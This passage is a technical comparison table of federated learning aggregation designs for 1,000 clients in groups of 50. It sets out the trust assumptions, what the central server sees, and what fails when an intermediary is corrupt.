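The table applies to 1,000 clients in 20 groups of 50, with one group average per report. A corrupt intermediary shares everything it learns with the central server and may report false numbers. In every design, clients must also trust their own software. In any of the layered designs, the intermediary could run on protected hardware, and clients would then rely on the chip and the published program instead of the operator.

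| Design | Whom the client must trust | What the central server sees | What fails if one intermediary is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat secure aggregation | Enough other clients not to collude with the server | The total over 1,000 clients | There is no intermediary. A corrupt server can try altered models or fake clients to isolate someone |
| Unmasked group sums | Its intermediary, with its plain update | 20 exact group sums | The updates of 50 clients leak, and the intermediary can invent the group's sum |
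| Secure aggregation in each group | Enough of the other 49 members not to collude | 20 exact group sums | No single update leaks unless enough members collude or are fake. The intermediary can still invent the sum |
| Masked relays | The key dealer, or the key exchange that replaces it, and enough other clients | The total over 1,000 clients | The relay can falsify the total unnoticed. With pairwise masks no update leaks, but the guarantees for a dealer's keys do not cover a relay that helps the server |
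| Noisy intermediaries, plain updates | Its intermediary, with its plain update and with adding the noise | 20 noisy group averages | The 50 clients lose their protection against the server, and the intermediary can invent the average. The other 950 clients keep their guarantee |
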